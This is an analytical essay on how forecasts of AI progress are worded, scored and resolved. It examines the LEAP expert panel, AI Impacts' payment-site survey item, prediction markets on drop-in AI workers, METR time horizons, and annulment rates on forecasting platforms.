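The institute accepted much of this. By early December 2025, it had changed the paper to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers still defended the design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so the institute could never score a direct question about it, whereas it can count votes. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that some people will call progress rapid whatever happens, and that even they can usefully forecast what their colleagues will say. He also argued that the error had little effect on the paper as a whole,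 which had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence.

titotal agrees that the rest of the paper stands, but notes that only a handful of its 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and that this one was a prime candidate for quotation. The remedy that titotal proposes is to ask twice: once for the panellist's own probability of each scenario, which nobody can score, and once for the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, which the institute can score. This seems right. It would meet the institute's need for accountability and still record what experts believe, at the cost of a slightly longer survey.

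### The charge of anchoring

Bouchard had first complained that the question risked anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a figure or example they have just seen. All three LEAP scenarios describe considerable progress, and even the slow one has household robots that can load a dishwasher with occasional help. If the mildest option is already ambitious, panellists may treat it as the cautious answer and adjust everything else upwards. To support this, Bouchard cites a Metaculus forecast that put the arrival of a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032. The comparison is loose, because the Metaculus question sets many conditions that the slow scenario doesn't.

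The LEAP author who replied pointed out that panellists had to pick the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. Other LEAP questions let them express much lower expectations. Opinions of the slow scenario also varied widely, from Bouchard, who thought it described something close to human-level AI, to people who told the institute that AI had already reached it in 2025. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that the answers were evidence against anchoring, because panellists would have given the slow scenario far more than 28% if they had thought it a high bar.

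Tereick's argument doesn't work, as Bouchard replied, because anchoring could be why the figure was only 28%. We can't tell how a question's wording affects answers from a single version of it. For the same reason, Bouchard has no evidence that the scenarios shifted anyone's answer. To find out, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a version with a stagnation scenario and compare the results. It told Bouchard that it was building tests of wording into LEAP.

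### What to check before quoting a date

In a later LEAP result, which the Forecasting Research Institute announced in the spring of 2026, most experts expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. Before repeating that date, a reader should know that the forecast again depends on a vote, and comes true only if more than half of LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists. This time, though, the institute asked for the probability of that majority, so the answer is a probability.

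A familiar label can have several definitions, even within one announcement. In the main text of its announcement, the institute requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labor. In a footnote, the institute instead requires a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. A system could meet the first definition years before it met the second.

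People often leave out the conditions when they quote a forecast date. The 2050 forecast gives a 50% chance of agreement by then, assuming that the panel will agree at some point before 2100. The median expert gives that assumption an 80% chance, so a panellist who gave the median answers would see only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. Under the same assumption, she would give a 75% chance by 2065, or 60% overall. Her overall chance would therefore reach 50% between 2050 and 2065.

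It also helps to know whether respondents gave years or probabilities, and what they had read just before. A second version of the question, put to similar people, helps most because the difference between the two answers gives some idea of how much the wording matters. Few surveys include one, but AI Impacts did.

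## Defining completion without human help

The payment-site item in the 2023 survey is only 28 words long. The agent gets "a set of specifications" and has to build the site "from scratch" and "without more input from humans". Respondents had to imagine the other details. One might picture an agent that produces a rough but working shop on its fifth try, after a developer has opened all the accounts it needs, while another might picture a service that a shopkeeper could trust with customers' card numbers. These two respondents could give dates years apart even if they had the same expectations about AI progress.

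Grace and colleagues could leave these gaps because no prize or score depended on the answers. Anyone who scores forecasts or pays out on them has to fill the gaps, and three wordings do so in very different ways.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, in the winter of 2024–25. In it, 421 people forecast the scores AI systems would reach on several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Manifold, a prediction-market site that uses play money, copied the questions. Its market on one of these benchmarks, *What will be the best normalized score achieved …*, gives AI Digest's eligibility rule in full. A system counts if it "operates within realistic deployment constraints" and has no unfair advantage over the people who tried the same tasks.

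The wording of Manifold's question *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* relies on *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. According to a summary in the newsletter issue *#43*, a company would onboard such a worker like a human hire, and the worker would use Slack and other software and work independently on large projects for weeks at a time. At one point, traders gave a 61% chance that such workers would be developed by the end of 2027.

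Metaculus' *When will it be reported (in mainstream media) that Open AI thinks …* (2024) uses the third wording, in which forecasters predict when the media will report that OpenAI believes it has reached "level 3", meaning agents that can reliably carry out tasks over several days.

| Wording | What the agent starts with | Cost limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, payment site | A set of specifications | None | Nobody |
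| AI Digest, benchmark scores | The same task as the human testers | Human wages for the same work | The survey's organisers |
| Manifold, drop-in worker | Roughly what a new employee would get | None stated | Aschenbrenner, or else the market's creator |
| Metaculus, level 3 | Not stated | None stated | OpenAI, through the media |

### What people may do before and during the run

The phrase "without more input" does not limit how much work people do before the agent starts. They might give it one page of specifications, or a folder with page designs, a database layout and a list of tests. Preparing that folder is much of a web developer's job, so agents will reach the milestone earlier if they start with the folder rather than the single page.

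One trader in the drop-in market saw a similar problem across a whole company. He expected firms to write detailed files describing each job, with many example situations, and to keep correcting the files as the agent made mistakes. He also thought an agent would need far more feedback than a new employee. An agent with this support might finish its daily work alone, but he doubted it would be "drop-in" and bet against the market.

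A repair is the easiest kind of help to classify once the run has started. If a developer fixes the checkout page, the agent has not finished the site by itself. Answers to the agent's questions are harder to classify, because a good human developer asks the client questions too. In the comments on Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?*, a trader posted criteria that the AI model Claude 3.7 had drafted for a drop-in worker. They allow no human intervention between "initial instruction and final review", but they also require the worker to ask clarifying questions, which a person would presumably have to answer. Forbidding people to answer the agent's questions delays the milestone a lot if the specifications are vague, but hardly at all if they are complete.

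Approval steps and account requirements can delay a milestone for reasons that have little to do with ability. Many agents stop for permission before they spend money or publish anything. If a single click counts as help, the date depends partly on how cautious the agent's developer is. Payment companies also check the identity of anyone who opens an account, and an agent has no identity documents. If the agent must open its own account, the date may depend on a change in the law.

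### Tools, attempts and money

AI Digest permits tools and scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it run code, keep notes and check its own results. This brings dates forward, because engineers can build scaffolding for a particular kind of task well before anyone sells a general product that does the task as well. However, an agent cannot use the internet if the human testers couldn't, and the organisers can adjust or reject a score if the system's training data gave it a substantial advantage.

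AI Digest decides for each benchmark how many attempts to allow. On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, it accepted a result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that used the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each problem, as picked by an automatic scorer. AI Digest considered this fair because the human testers could also see their scores as they worked. But it rejected a score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, because o3 had made five attempts at each. Binksmith and colleagues explain that an engineer fixing a real fault usually can't consult the hidden tests that decide whether the fix works. The rules of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* also exclude repeated attempts, because the human testers on that benchmark of everyday computer tasks apparently had only one attempt.

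Allowing extra attempts at the payment site also raises the question of who picks the one that works. If an agent builds five sites and a person finds the working one, the person has done the testing. The five attempts amount to one long attempt if the agent runs the test payments and picks the site itself.

AI Impacts set no cost limit for the payment site task, although its definition of high-level machine intelligence requires machines to work more cheaply than people. AI Digest limits spending on computing to what a person would be paid for the same work. It can be hard to check whether a run meets this limit. When o3 reportedly scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, AI Digest didn't know whether the run had cost less than human mathematicians would, and it listed the score as an unconfirmed best guess.

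For its 2026 survey, AI Digest added a procedure for limiting how much an agent's run may cost, which appears in the Manifold market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31, 2026?* Suppose a benchmark has five jobs, for which people would charge $100, $200, $300, $1,000 and $5,000, and an agent completes any three of them. The organisers add up the prices of the three cheapest jobs, which comes to $600. For each of the two failures, they add $300, the price of the most expensive of those three. The agent's whole run may therefore cost up to $1,200, even if it completed the $5,000 job.

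The LEAP expert panel's cost limit sounds similar but can be much tighter. According to Bouchard, computing may cost no more than the salary of a suitable professional "using the same amount of time" on the task. If a web developer on $50 an hour would need 40 hours for the payment site and an agent needs two, the agent could spend $2,000 under AI Digest's limit but only $100 under LEAP's, read literally. The Forecasting Research Institute probably didn't mean to penalise agents for being fast, but a forecaster who read the limit literally would give a later date.

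The creator of the AGI market rules out a system that is both slower and more expensive than a person, but might accept one that is slower and much cheaper.

### How good and how often

AI Impacts asked about a website with "secure payment integration" but didn't define "secure", so respondents could decide for themselves how well the site had to protect card numbers. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, human evaluators compare the agent's work with a person's and judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept it, as Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* describes the standard. Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024), a market on intern-level machine-learning engineering, has a much lower standard. It requires the model to turn a research paper into a rough draft of working code, which may have bugs. Agents will meet that standard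 well before they produce work that clients accept.

The required success rate can move the date even more. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each of the payment site's forty steps right finishes only 13% of its sites. In five attempts, it has about an even chance of producing a working site, which is enough for a demonstration. To finish nine out of ten sites on the first attempt, it would need to get 99.7% of steps right, which means cutting its error rate to about a twentieth of what it was.

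AI Impacts gave no success rate for its payment site task. LEAP requires an agent to work "reliably", but what that means depends on the context. Claude 3.7 drafted more precise criteria, which require a success rate of at least 90% in at least three kinds of office work, with no more supervision than an average employee needs.

### Who judges, and on what evidence

The drop-in market resolves Yes if it is publicly known by 24 December 2027 that someone has built something that "roughly equates to" the worker in the essay. A worker that is only for a company's internal use would count. The market's creator will accept Aschenbrenner's verdict if he gives one, and will otherwise use his own judgment.

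Traders couldn't agree on what they were betting on. One asked whether the worker had to be general or could be a software engineer, which he thought much easier. Another listed several possible meanings, from a demonstration, through a service that companies can rent, to the replacement of half of all knowledge workers. A third pointed out that internal use was enough, so replacing half of all knowledge workers couldn't be a requirement. It was still unclear how well the worker must perform and who outside the company could check. A public bet offered in *AI and Its Consequences* reuses the phrase and quotes two paragraphs of the essay beside it, so both sides at least have the same text to interpret.

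The traders also disagreed about the judge. One suggested that Aschenbrenner has a modest incentive to confirm his own prediction, and asked how much people's forecasts would change if the market's creator decided alone. A trader replied that his would fall from about 60% to about 50%. This is only one person's answer, but the choice of judge accounted for about a sixth of his forecast.

The level 3 question depends even more on what one party thinks. The newspaper report that would settle it is easy to find, but could appear long before outsiders had seen such an agent, or long after OpenAI had one. The "community prediction" in the version that Metaculus displayed, a median of May 2025, came from only one forecaster.

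In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met this goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

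By that definition, an agent can be a research intern while people keep helping it. OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Most of those successes would not count under AI Impacts' phrase "without more input from humans". The tasks were also shorter than the "few days" in the definition, and OpenAI acknowledged that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

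OpenAI published the intervention figure itself, and human interns work under direction too. But OpenAI also set the target, defined the term, collected the evidence and declared the result, and outsiders can't inspect the work. An AI classifier decided whether agents had succeeded, and the published success rates exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome. The definition includes no minimum success rate, so it isn't clear what result would have counted as missing the target.

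*AI for AI 1* used a different test, whether its creator could use the model "instead of hiring an intern". This is stricter than OpenAI's definition because the model has to replace a person, but looser because none of the tasks listed has to take days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) describes OpenAI's system as working alongside researchers, who decide what needs doing and hand bounded pieces to several agents at once.

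It's also unclear whether OpenAI's announcement would settle the level 3 question. A strict reader would say no, because OpenAI neither mentioned level 3 nor called its agents reliable. A looser reader could point to press reports that OpenAI believed its agents could do work lasting several days. The two might also disagree about whether to count those days in the agent's time or a researcher's, since an agent may finish in an afternoon what takes a researcher most of a week.

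Letting the developer judge completion will usually make the date earlier, since the developer sees its systems first and benefits from announcing success. The creator of the AGI market therefore won't simply take Altman's word, and will "err on the side of disbelieving". Developers may have the opposite incentive when an ability is dangerous. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that many people in AI Digest's survey expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity benchmark, though this worry turned out to be exaggerated.

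Independent judges are slower and have less complete evidence. AI Digest settled its RE-Bench question with a result that covered only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks two other leading models might have done better if anyone had tested them. For 2026, the organisers may count a model released that year even if it is tested later. Eli Lifland has the final say on these decisions. He also handled the 2025 decisions and, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, kept his name off the leaderboard for that reason.

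Platforms have a practical reason to rely on other people's reports. Metaculus rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are especially important, according to its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. That is enough time to check a news report, but not to have an agent build ten websites.

### How often questions fail

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and leaves some questions unscored when the criteria can't settle them. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, for example if two witnesses disagree about whether a developer helped the agent. It annuls a question if the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed, which might happen if the benchmark named in the question closed down.

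In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%. They used AI agents to write 1,499 questions, and a professional forecaster checked 100 of them. Three needed annulling because the expected data never appeared. From this, the team estimates an annulment rate of about 4%, with a plausible range of 1% to 8%. The rate also depends on who judges the questions. On their own, the three AI agents that first resolved the questions would have annulled none of the 1,499.

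Polymarket settles its markets through a system called UMA, in which a proposed outcome stands unless someone challenges it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that only about 1.5% of proposals to UMA are challenged. Holders of UMA's token vote on challenged proposals, which takes two to four days. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) identifies ambiguous wording as one source of problems. The 1.5% can't be compared directly with Metaculus' 8%, because a badly worded question causes no dispute if the outcome is obvious or too little money is at stake for anyone to object.

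These rates cover questions on every subject, and they may understate the problem for AI agents. The organisers could not settle one of the 11 forecasts in AI Digest's 2025 survey, on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how well its models persuade people, because OpenAI had dropped that category in April 2025. In May, they expected to be unable to settle the item on chemical, biological and nuclear threats as well, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked them, but within a year they resolved it as Yes.

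Metaculus has annulled even popular questions. About 1,300 people forecast on *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery …* (2025), a question about orders placed through major AI products. They put the chance at 75%, and Metaculus annulled the question 20 days after it opened. After 185 people had forecast on when AI would forecast better than Metaculus users, Metaculus annulled that question too.

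Ordinary words cause trouble in forecasts about other fields too. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about cultured meat that became hard to settle near the end of 2021 because nobody had defined what it means for a restaurant to "regularly sell" a dish. An arbiter had to decide. For partial successes, Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends that the market's creator resolve it at a percentage, such as 75% Yes. That seems fair if an agent built the site but needed one small hint, although people must still trust the creator to pick the number.

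More precise wording also has drawbacks. In a discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a commenter noted that Metaculus questions sometimes resolve against the obvious answer because of a technicality, and that many people wouldn't bother to write a question if every one had to be that precise. This is a good defence of vague questions as conversation starters, but a weaker one once somebody quotes the resulting price as a forecast.

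### Rewriting the payment-site item

A question writer could turn the survey item into the following question: "Will an AI agent build payment websites without human help by 31 December 2028?" It resolves Yes if a published test meets all these conditions:

1. A web developer writes specifications of up to 2,000 words for each of ten different shops. Before each run, someone opens a hosting account and a payment account in test mode, which simulates card payments, and gives the agent the login details.
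2. After the run starts, nobody gives the agent information, edits its files, approves a step, restarts it or deals with its accounts. If it asks a question, it gets the automatic reply "Use your own judgment."
3. The agent itself may be unreleased. It may use any other software that was publicly available a month before the developer wrote the specifications, except a ready-made shop.
4. The agent gets one run per shop and submits one site. During the run it may test and rebuild the site as often as it likes.
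5. Each run takes at most 72 hours and costs at most $2,000.
6. Before the runs, the developer writes 30 checks for each shop, based only on the specifications. They include an accepted card, a declined card and a refund. A site passes if it meets all 30 and a security tester, working for eight hours, can neither read customers' data nor get goods without paying.
7. At least eight of the ten sites pass.
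8. An organisation with no financial ties to the agent's developer runs the test and publishes the specifications, logs and results by the deadline. If nobody publishes such a test, the question resolves No.

An agent that succeeds half the time would pass eight or more times in about 5% of such tests, compared with about 93% for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. Metaculus staff could read the published results within their 15 minutes. The last condition makes this question about demonstration rather than feasibility, so someone who answered 2028 to the survey item could give a later date here without contradicting themselves.

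Suppose the agent asks during a run whether the listed prices include sales tax, which the specifications don't mention. It gets the automatic reply, assumes the prices include tax, and adds a note to the checkout page. If the site passes its checks, the run counts as completed without human help, because nobody gave the agent any information and none of the checks can depend on tax.

In another run, the payment company locks the account until a person uploads identification. An employee does this in two minutes, and the agent finishes the site. The site still counts as a failure because a person dealt with an account after the start. This is harsh, since the agent did nothing wrong, but two strangers applying the rule would reach the same verdict. The agent can also fail two sites this way and still pass the test.

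The wording leaves the last case unclear. Long before the test, the agent's developer released a free kit containing a checkout page, an order database and a refund button, and the agent adapts it for all ten shops. One judge might consider the kit a ready-made shop, while another might consider it a collection of parts like those every web developer uses. The question writer can fix this by defining a ready-made shop as software that can take a test payment before anyone has added or changed any code. A judge could then install the kit and try to buy something. She should add the definition before forecasting opens, because Metaculus strongly discourages later changes.

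## Expert panels asked repeatedly since 2025

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asks the same people five or six forecasting questions about once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Every question comes with resolution criteria and background data, and panellists give written reasons for their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. AI Impacts estimated about 16 minutes for its questionnaire.

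Because the panel stays the same, the institute can compare each person's old and new answers, as it did for 264 experts and superforecasters in the eighth survey. It can also use near-term answers to judge distant ones, which isn't possible with a one-off survey about dates decades away. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but the institute will soon know which panellists came closest on AI performance in 2026 and can then check whether those people expect faster or slower progress after that.

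This check is weaker than it seems, because forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together. If one new model beats expectations on both coding and mathematics, everyone who leaned towards fast progress looks accurate on a dozen questions, though they may have been right about only one thing. Panellists can also compare their forecasts with others' once the institute reports results, so after a year or two they may no longer think like experts outside the panel.

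### How the institute chose its experts

The institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, whereas AI Impacts wrote to everyone who had published at certain venues. The institute drew up lists in four fields. The computer scientists were highly cited authors or had written top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists included people known for work on AI and technology. The industry list covered contributors to leading AI models and staff of well-funded AI companies, and the policy list covered researchers at think tanks and similar bodies.

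| Field | People on the lists | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These rows account for 280 of the 339 experts. The rest were presumably recruited in two other ways. Invited experts recommended 172 more people, and the institute invited everyone on *Time* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI. Overall, about 7% of the people on the four lists took part, roughly half the response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The lower rate isn't surprising, since LEAP takes most of an hour every month, while the AI Impacts survey took 15 minutes once.

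Some groups were much more likely to join than others. Among those who answered the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of the target group. People working at leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of the target group. The institute corrects for this by raking, a standard polling method that gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups. It adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another until the sample roughly matches the target group on all of them. Raking reduced the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and raised the share from leading labs to 16%, but barely changed the headline forecasts.

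So the surplus of effective altruists probably didn't distort the results much. The shortage of lab staff is harder to correct. Raking makes each lab employee's answer count about twice, but it can't recover the views of colleagues who declined, who may know more about unreleased systems. When the institute regrouped people by current employer, 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

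The four fields gave similar forecasts, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant. Experts disagree a great deal, but mostly with people in their own field. To compare this disagreement with each person's own doubts, Murphy and colleagues pool everyone's probability distributions and split the variance of the result:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' means

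Suppose one expert expects a score of 10, another expects 30, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10. The variance from the experts' own uncertainty is 100. Their means are each 10 away from the average of 20, so the variance from disagreement is also 100. Across LEAP's questions the split was almost as even, with 49% of the variance coming from uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. Recruiting more experts would measure the median more precisely, but it wouldn't remove the uncertainty or the disagreement.

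### Software tasks that take a person eight hours

LEAP's forecasts about time horizons come closest to asking when agents will finish work unaided. The time horizon is a measure devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR estimates how long each task in a set of mostly software tasks takes a skilled person, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

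P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% and 80% horizons are two points on this curve. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, t = h / 4^(1/k). A made-up agent with a 50% horizon of 15 hours and a k of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. Comparing one agent's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon can therefore introduce a fivefold error.

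All of LEAP's forecasts here are for the 80% horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute collected them between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and told panellists that the best figure at the start was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

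On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's end-of-year forecast and about 20 minutes below the experts'. The forecasts were for the longest horizon reached by 31 December, so later models could raise the final figure but not lower it.

Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist, had predicted six hours by the end of the year. In late October, he judged that this forecast was on track (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). If he is right, all three medians were far too low, even though they were for a date only eight months away.

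The forecasts in the table's two columns also imply an odd slowdown after 2026. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that pace it would pass eight hours around September 2027, but the experts' median year is 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 takes between two and a half and just over three years. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to between 10 and 20 months per doubling, while the public's imply about seven years per doubling.

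Together, the medians from the two questions imply a large slowdown soon after the survey, though they may not match any one panellist's forecast. There are good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on money or computing power, but some panellists may have extended a straight line where the past data followed a curve. Todd says he made a similar mistake in 2025, when he didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step on a logarithmic scale as one from 10% to 20%.

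Forecasters may also have wondered whether METR would still be able to measure an eight-hour horizon. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Even with the larger set, METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. An agent with an 80% horizon of eight hours and the same k as the made-up agent would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. METR needs many more long tasks to settle the question cleanly, and these are expensive to write and to time people on.

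Even a reliable eight-hour horizon would apply to only one kind of work. An agent that reached it could still fail to launch the payment site from the AI Impacts survey if the site took a developer a week or the specifications left important decisions open.

### A coding forecast overtaken within weeks

LEAP's clearest miss so far was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, about five years earlier than forecast.

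The institute cautions that systems may score lower on later sets of problems, because the benchmark's problems change over time and GPT-5.2 achieved its score on the set from the third quarter of 2025. But the 33% still counts, so the question can't resolve below it.

A reader commenting on the institute's announcement gave another reason for caution, which is that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. When the survey opened, the four leading models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Luck matters a lot in a test this short. A model that can solve 20% of such problems in the long run has about a 16% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If four equally good models try independently, there is about an even chance that at least one of them will do so. Forecasters asked for the *best* score on a small test should therefore name a higher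 figure than they expect from a typical good model, and many panellists may not have done so.

Luck probably explains only part of the miss. Todd gives a higher figure than the institute, 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems. A model with a long-run success rate of 20% would solve that many in fewer than one in 200 runs of the test. LEAP's mathematics forecast was also too low, on a much larger test. In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and Todd reports a score of 94% by September 2026.

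Neither benchmark tests whole jobs. A contest problem is fully specified and has an answer that a computer can check, so an agent can solve it without finding out what a client wants. The missed forecasts are evidence that experts underestimated the pace of AI progress, but weaker evidence that they will be wrong about unassisted work by the same number of years.

### From long tasks to every occupation

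In the same spring 2026 survey as the time-horizon forecasts, the median LEAP expert thought it 80% likely that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, or 20% without that assumption. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

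The experts' date for AGI is therefore twenty years after their date for eight-hour software tasks. The institute's definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation, explains part of the gap. A system could outperform nearly all programmers, accountants and translators and still fall short of the definition because of one occupation that depends on long relationships or unwritten information. The panel must also recognise that the system has met the definition, which may take years of use. Even so, Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the top AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

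Superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both the eight-hour horizon and AGI. In the first four surveys, by contrast, experts usually expected faster progress when the two groups disagreed.

LEAP has also asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will each report a valuation of $10 billion or more, a question that touches on AI running a business. The median expert gave an even chance by the end of 2032, the public by 2031 and superforecasters by 2033. The median forecaster in all three groups gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027. However, a small payroll is an indirect sign of what agents can do. Three such companies could exist before any agent had run a business alone, because five founders could make every important decision themselves and hire contractors for the rest, and because investors value a company by what they hope it will earn. Agents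 could also be running thousands of small businesses without any of them reaching a $10 billion valuation.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

The next two surveys asked about the consequences of AI progress rather than when AI would gain particular abilities. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists forecast harms under slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* applies the same method to benefits. The median expert expected advanced economies to be growing 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with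 about 2% a year over the past two decades.

Asking in this form avoids the dispute over how LEAP measured the chance of rapid progress, because panellists take the scenario as given. However, many of the answers will be impossible to score. If progress is slow, for example, there will be no way to check the $70 billion forecast.

A 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the institute reports forecasts from economists, AI industry staff, policy specialists, superforecasters and the public on how likely different speeds of AI progress are and how each would affect the economy. According to *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, a short news summary, the study's 159 experts gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI systems can act with the independence of a chief executive and complete complex research. In that scenario, the share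 of American adults in the labor force could fall to 59.3% by 2030, dropping below 60% for the first time in five decades.

The 59.3% applies to a scenario that these experts consider unlikely, so it is not what they expect in 2030. The 14% is lower than the LEAP panel's 23% for its own rapid scenario, but that does not show that these experts are more sceptical, because LEAP's figure was a forecast share of votes and the two groups were different people.

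In 2025, METR and the institute ran a much smaller pilot that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI matched top human researchers at AI research. The experts had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, but METR says they don't represent AI specialists in general.

The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The team measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power behind a model with improvements in algorithms. If a lab uses twice as much computing power, and its new algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The speed of progress counts as having tripled if effective compute grows as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

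The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then answered again, assuming that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Both groups would have learned little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, whose machine-learning problems take about a day, because many already expected that by 2027. These results modestly support the idea that success at longer tasks is a better sign that AI can take over research, although the month-long projects also differed from RE-Bench in other ways.

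Experts and superforecasters agreed about speed but not about consequences. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use within a year and a rise in disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for all four, while experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. In their written reasons, experts mostly treated the acceleration as implying AGI, while superforecasters were split on that and pointed to physical limits and human intervention.

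With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers. If they had answered 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the median would be 20%. Replacing the expert who answered 15% with one who answered 60% would raise it to 32.5%. Even if the eight were a random sample of all such experts, the 93% confidence interval for the true median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, here 5% to 60%. The pilot is useful for testing questions and learning why people disagree, but its 20% median is not reliable enough to quote as what AI experts believe.

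LEAP's medians are far steadier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts. With a random sample of that size, the true median would lie between about the 44th and 56th percentiles of the answers 95 times in 100. For the 57 industry professionals alone, the range widens to roughly the 37th to the 63rd, so a difference of a year or two between fields could easily be chance. The gap between the 58 superforecasters who answered and the full group of experts could also be chance. Because neither group is a random sample, these ranges account only for chance in who was sampled, not for the views of people who declined the invitation.

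## Prediction platforms and markets on remote work and running a business

Anyone can write a question on Metaculus or Manifold, so these platforms cover subjects that the expert panels haven't, such as whether an AI system could make a million dollars from an online shop. But the five main questions discussed here had only 7 to 57 participants each, far fewer than LEAP's expert panel.

### How a few people produce a probability

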